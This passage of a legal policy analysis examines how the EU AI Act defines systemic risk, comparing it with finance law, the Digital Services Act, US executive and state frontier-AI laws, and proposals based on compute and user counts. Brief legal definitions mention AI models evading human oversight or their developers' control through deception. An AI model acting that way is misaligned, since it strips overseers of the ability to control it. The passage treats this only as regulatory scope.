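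*Bench-2-CoP* measures the gap between common benchmarks and the Code of Practice. Prandi and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies they test. They first compared the model's classifications with those of human experts on 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

| Topic in the Code | Questions out of 194,955 |
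| --- | --- |
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

They also grouped the topics under the Code's four specified risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control.

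The figure for manipulation is misleading because it consists almost entirely of questions about hallucination and bias, and a model that gets a history date wrong isn't manipulating anyone. The zeros are real but unsurprising, because the six benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and included no tests built to measure dangerous capabilities, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their result supports the limited conclusion that a company can't show it has examined the Code's risks by reporting its scores on popular benchmarks.

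Counting questions also can't show whether general scores predict specific dangers. A test with no questions about viruses may still be a good guide to which models could help someone grow one, just as mathematics marks may predict who will do well in physics. Prandi and colleagues mention research which found that general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. This suggests that the two kinds of test are related, but if models do better on safety tests because they are more capable, a safety score could make the most powerful models look the least dangerous. Tests of what a model could do for an attacker avoid this problem, because a high score on them counts as a warning.

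The link could also hold for some dangers and not others. Software attacks draw on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a general score that includes coding should be a fair guide to them. It is a poorer guide to dangers that depend on specialist training data, such as those from protein design. Epoch AI's collection already contains the cyber tests Cybench and ExploitBench alongside general ones, so the AI Office could use existing results to check the link for software attacks, particularly among models near its chosen threshold. For biology, it would need to run more tests of its own.

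Until then, a general score is safer as a way to decide which models need detailed testing than as a reason to exempt the others. Selecting a harmless model by mistake means the provider pays for some unnecessary tests, but if a dangerous model is exempted, nobody may look for the danger.

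## Defining the risk separately from the covered models

A better compute figure or benchmark would change which models fall into the upper tier, but not the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A serious danger would still stop counting as systemic once ordinary models posed it to the same degree. Hacker and colleagues think the definition contains a "conceptual error" because it mixes up what makes a risk systemic with which providers should have to deal with it. They would put the two in separate provisions.

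### Harm first, then scope

Under the proposal, the definition of systemic risk would describe the harm, regardless of how advanced the model is. A separate provision would state which models fall under Article 55. The suggested thresholds include a minimum amount of training compute, a minimum benchmark score, a release date after a certain point, or the size of the company. The legislature could choose among these to spare small firms, to give companies a clear rule, or to concentrate enforcement where the danger is most likely. A provider below the threshold would be exempt by the legislature's choice, even if its model posed a systemic risk. Under the present text, the same provider can argue that its model is incapable of posing such a risk.

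To describe the harm, Hacker and colleagues collected definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems. They drew four criteria from them:

- Scale: the damage reaches a large part of a society or of some other system.
- Collective harm: the damage exceeds the sum of individual losses, for example when people stop trusting the evidence that courts rely on.
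- Irreversibility: the damage may be hard or impossible to undo.
- Complexity: connections between systems let a failure spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

These criteria make the clearest difference for hallucination. Hacker and colleagues cite a study of medical literature reviews in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Since the better model made up less, the risk is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to covering it under the present Act, perhaps by arguing that a better model's falsehoods are more convincing. Under the four criteria, a wrong birthday is a local mistake. When ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, it seriously harmed him, but the harm is not systemic if such cases remain exceptional. Plausible falsehoods that reach millions of people and slowly wear down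 trust in news and public debate would be systemic.

Hacker and colleagues don't specify whether a risk has to meet all four criteria. Their three main examples (discrimination, hallucination and environmental damage) meet all of them on their account, so they don't show whether a risk that meets only two would count as systemic. For example, a cyberattack that closed every bank in a country for two days would be large and spread fast, but most of the damage might be reversible.

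### What a new Article 3(65) could look like

Hacker and colleagues offer no draft text. The wording below is only an illustration of how the separation might work.

> "Systemic risk" means a risk that one or more general-purpose AI models will contribute materially to serious harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be one that could occur on a large scale and could also damage shared institutions, be hard to reverse, or spread from one system to others. The duties in Article 55 apply to the provider of any general-purpose AI model that was trained with more than [number] operations or has more than [number] monthly users in the Union.

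This version requires scale and at least one of the other three criteria. It also drops the Union market condition, as Hacker and colleagues recommend. The table compares it with the present definition, read as requiring a risk to be markedly greater in the leading models.

| Danger | Article 3(65) today | Illustrative redraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The newest models help amateurs grow a virus far more than older ones do | Systemic | Systemic |
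| Free older models catch up and help just as much | No longer systemic | Systemic |
| Popular chatbots spread falsehoods, but newer ones do so less | Probably not systemic | Systemic |
| A chatbot gets one person's birthday wrong | Not systemic | Not systemic |

An official could apply the first provision without knowing which capabilities are high-impact. The AI Office could therefore identify models that pose systemic risks and then check whether they also have high benchmark scores. This would test whether a benchmark is a strong predictor of systemic risk, as Recital 111 requires. The redraft would also remove a contradiction in how the Act treats popular models. The Commission can designate them because of their reach, but on a strict reading of Article 3(65), they can't carry systemic risks.

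All this depends on the second provision containing numbers. If the legislature redefined the risk but applied the duties to "the most advanced models", providers would be as unsure as they are now about who is covered.

### Systemic risk in finance and on platforms

Other laws already define large-scale risks, and they can be compared by whether an official could identify the risk without first ranking the firms or models.

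EU financial law passes this test. The 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, quoted by Hacker and colleagues, defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. An official could apply this definition to a run on small savings banks as easily as to the collapse of a very large bank. That matters because small failures can become systemic, as in the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. A definition limited to risks specific to the largest banks might have missed those failures.

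The financial definition would not transfer directly to AI. Carey points out that systemic risk in finance arises from dependencies inside the financial system, while many of the risks of general-purpose models arise from their contact with society. Regulators of AI also have much less past experience to work from, because financial crises are well documented while the systemic risks of AI models are, in Carey's words, "speculative, diffuse".

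The Digital Services Act has no general definition of systemic risk. Its Article 34 instead lists four categories that very large platforms and search engines must assess:

- illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

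Article 33 sets the scope separately, at 45 million monthly users in the EU. An official can see that a platform is spreading false voting instructions without knowing how many users it has, and needs the user count only to decide whether the platform has the extra duties.

### Catastrophic risk in American law

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used specific dangers to identify the models it covered. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. Coverage depended on a model's own abilities rather than its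 rank among other models, so someone had to test the model to learn whether the order covered it.

The order therefore used compute as a stopgap. Until officials had written technical conditions, companies had to report models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The largest version of the protein-design model ESM3 took roughly 10^24 operations to train, which would have exceeded the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

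California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the country's first law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

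- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

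New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text has the same figures for casualties, damage, compute and revenue, and adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an earlier version covered only models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million, but legislators dropped that condition to match California. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

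| Law | What makes a risk count | Where the main duties begin | Can an official identify the risk without a ranking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU financial law (2010 wording) | Disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the economy | Other financial laws decide | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Four listed categories, not exhaustive | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes |
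| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data, as a stopgap | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, but the model's compute must be known |
| AI Act | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant impact on the Union market | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation | No |

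The two state laws avoid rankings but still tie the risk to the covered models, because their definitions of catastrophic risk include the term "frontier model". Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could help a group release nerve gas in a railway station. Under California's law, that danger is not a catastrophic risk, however many people might die, because the model falls short of the 10^26 threshold. The legislature seems to have noticed the difficulty, since one of its findings is that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, which is impossible under the law's own definition. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft referred to any foundation model of a "large developer" and set the casualty figure at 100.

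The link could also narrow the definition of catastrophic risk when California updates its law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model to keep up with the technology. If the legislature raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, fewer risks would count as catastrophic, even though no danger had gone away.

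SB 53 improves on the AI Act in its choice of baseline. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or website. A danger therefore doesn't drop out of the definition just because older AI models catch up with the newest one.

### Counting a model's users

User numbers would suit the scope provision in the illustrative redraft, because compute and benchmarks both miss popular models of modest ability. Annex XIII sets a figure of 10,000 for registered business users but none for ordinary users. For them, point (g) in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists only "the number of registered end-users". Registration is also a poor measure of use, because someone who signed up once and never returned counts as much as a daily user, and a chatbot that requires no account has no registered users.

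Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. People who only read an AI-written article wouldn't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would count towards every major model. For each model, a company would report three monthly figures: registered users of its own apps, IP addresses of visitors without an account, and customers who connect their own software to the model through an API. Only people who made more than a minimum number of requests that month would count. The regulator would add up the figures from all the companies that offer the model.

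Suppose a model has 3 million users in its developer's chatbot and 40,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app with 2 million users. The developer alone would report 3.04 million users. Once the homework company reports its own users, the total is 5.04 million. If 100,000 people use both the chatbot and the app, the true number is 4.94 million, so double counting would push the model over a threshold of 5 million. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible overall, which is plausible except for models near the threshold.

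Röttger and colleagues suggest a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would probably mean reports from hundreds of companies, and a trigger in the millions, which only the most popular models would reach. Since nobody knows how many Europeans use each model, companies would report for several months before the regulator set the exact numbers. The researchers reject two alternatives to company reports, download counts and surveys. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, and survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it.

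The proposal also has gaps. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" for any company that makes a model available, including cloud services that host other developers' models, whereas the Act's duties fall on the company that develops a model and places it on the market. They leave open whether the Act allows the regulator to demand reports from the hosts. A developer could also divide 8 million users among four versions of a model and report 2 million for each, unless the law required the versions to be counted together.

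The duties in Article 55 would also fit popular models unevenly. Röttger and colleagues note that protecting a model's weights from theft mainly helps against dangerous capabilities. It would do little about a widely used chatbot that repeats gender stereotypes. A redraft could attach different duties to each threshold, with bias assessments for popular models and weight security for capable ones. Some popular models are part of platforms that the Digital Services Act covers. For these models, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that risk assessments under that act are enough, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

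### Rare events, ageing lists and more firms

Definitions based on harm require somebody to estimate the chance of events that have rarely or never happened, which is hard to do from experience. If an event has a probability p each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, so ruling out an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without the event. Testers can run thousands of trials on a model, but they cannot run thousands of trials of its effects on society.

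The present Act already has this problem, because Article 3(2) defines risk by probability and severity, and providers in the upper tier have to assess it. Separating the provisions limits the damage from a bad forecast. Compute or user figures would determine whether a provider had duties, and the provider would estimate the risks only afterwards. An error in that estimate could distort the assessment but couldn't remove the provider from the tier.

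Lists are easier to apply than forecasts, but they become outdated. The three kinds of incident in SB 53 would not cover a model that destabilised financial markets through lawful trading. Because SB 53 requires a single incident, it also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as discrimination by a popular hiring tool. The Digital Services Act has no closed list, but Hacker and colleagues report complaints that this exposes the law to political pressure and to bargaining by platforms. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each use legitimate methods to identify systemic risks and reach incompatible results. The four criteria wouldn't settle such disagreements, since people can differ over what counts as irreversible or collective. A general definition with a list of examples that officials can update would at least let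 companies start with the obvious dangers.

Some harms arise from several models together. Hacker and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data could fail at the same time, for instance by leading many banks to sell the same assets at once. The illustrative redraft covers this by referring to "one or more" models, but no provider could find the danger by testing only its own models. Someone would have to monitor the whole market for AI models, as the European Systemic Risk Board does for finance.

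A wider definition of risk would give the companies already in the tier more to assess, but it wouldn't by itself bring in new ones, because the threshold determines who is in the tier. Hacker and colleagues, for example, count AI's contribution to climate change as a systemic risk, and a provider would struggle to estimate its share of a harm to which most of the economy contributes. The words "contribute materially" might exclude smaller contributions, but courts would have to decide which ones.

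A user threshold would extend the rules to new companies. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it could burden more providers and distract from what some people consider the most critical risks. It would also require officials who understand bias as well as officials who understand weapons and hacking, and the AI Office's safety unit is small. A high threshold would limit the number of companies covered but miss models with a few million users.

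### Who could make each change

| Change | Who can make it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define systemic risk by harm, without high-impact capabilities or the Union market | Parliament and Council | Amendment of Article 3(65) |
| State the scope of Article 55 separately | Parliament and Council | Amendment of Article 51 |
| Change the compute figure or add benchmarks | Commission | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
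| Put a user number or weights into Annex XIII | Commission | Delegated act under Article 52(4) |
| Classify models automatically by their number of users | Probably Parliament and Council | Amendment of Article 51 |
| Clarify "specific to" and "Union market" | Commission | Guidelines, which don't bind courts |

An amendment need not take long. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it was in force by July 2026. But that reform did not change the definitions, and reopening them could restart the argument over which risks the chapter should cover.

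The Commission can change which models are covered more easily than it can change the definition of the risk. It explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a delegated act could adjust the threshold or introduce "additional thresholds". It could also use its power to amend Annex XIII, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, to count monthly users instead of registered users and set a figure for them.

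A figure in Annex XIII would still not classify any model automatically, because the Commission would have to designate each one. It is doubtful whether the Commission could add a user threshold to Article 51 by delegated act. Recital 111, in the European Commission's copy, gives some support by allowing thresholds to take into account "the number of users" a model may affect. But Article 51(1)(a) concerns capabilities, which user numbers don't measure. Under the EU treaties, delegated acts may change only the non-essential elements of a law, and a provider could argue that a new ground for classification is essential.

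Guidelines are the quickest way to define the risk separately. Hacker and colleagues suggest using them, or a new recital, to clarify that an impact on the Union market includes damage to fundamental rights. The Commission could also name a fixed baseline for deciding whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. California's baseline of sources other than AI would stretch the word "specific", since it would include risks that every chatbot poses. A named older model, such as the GPT-4 of March 2023, would be easier to defend. The Commission would compare each new model's risks with that model's, even as other models improved, so a danger would remain systemic after free models also posed it. A provider could still challenge this reading in court, because Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models, and a risk that free models also pose may no longer be specific to those models.
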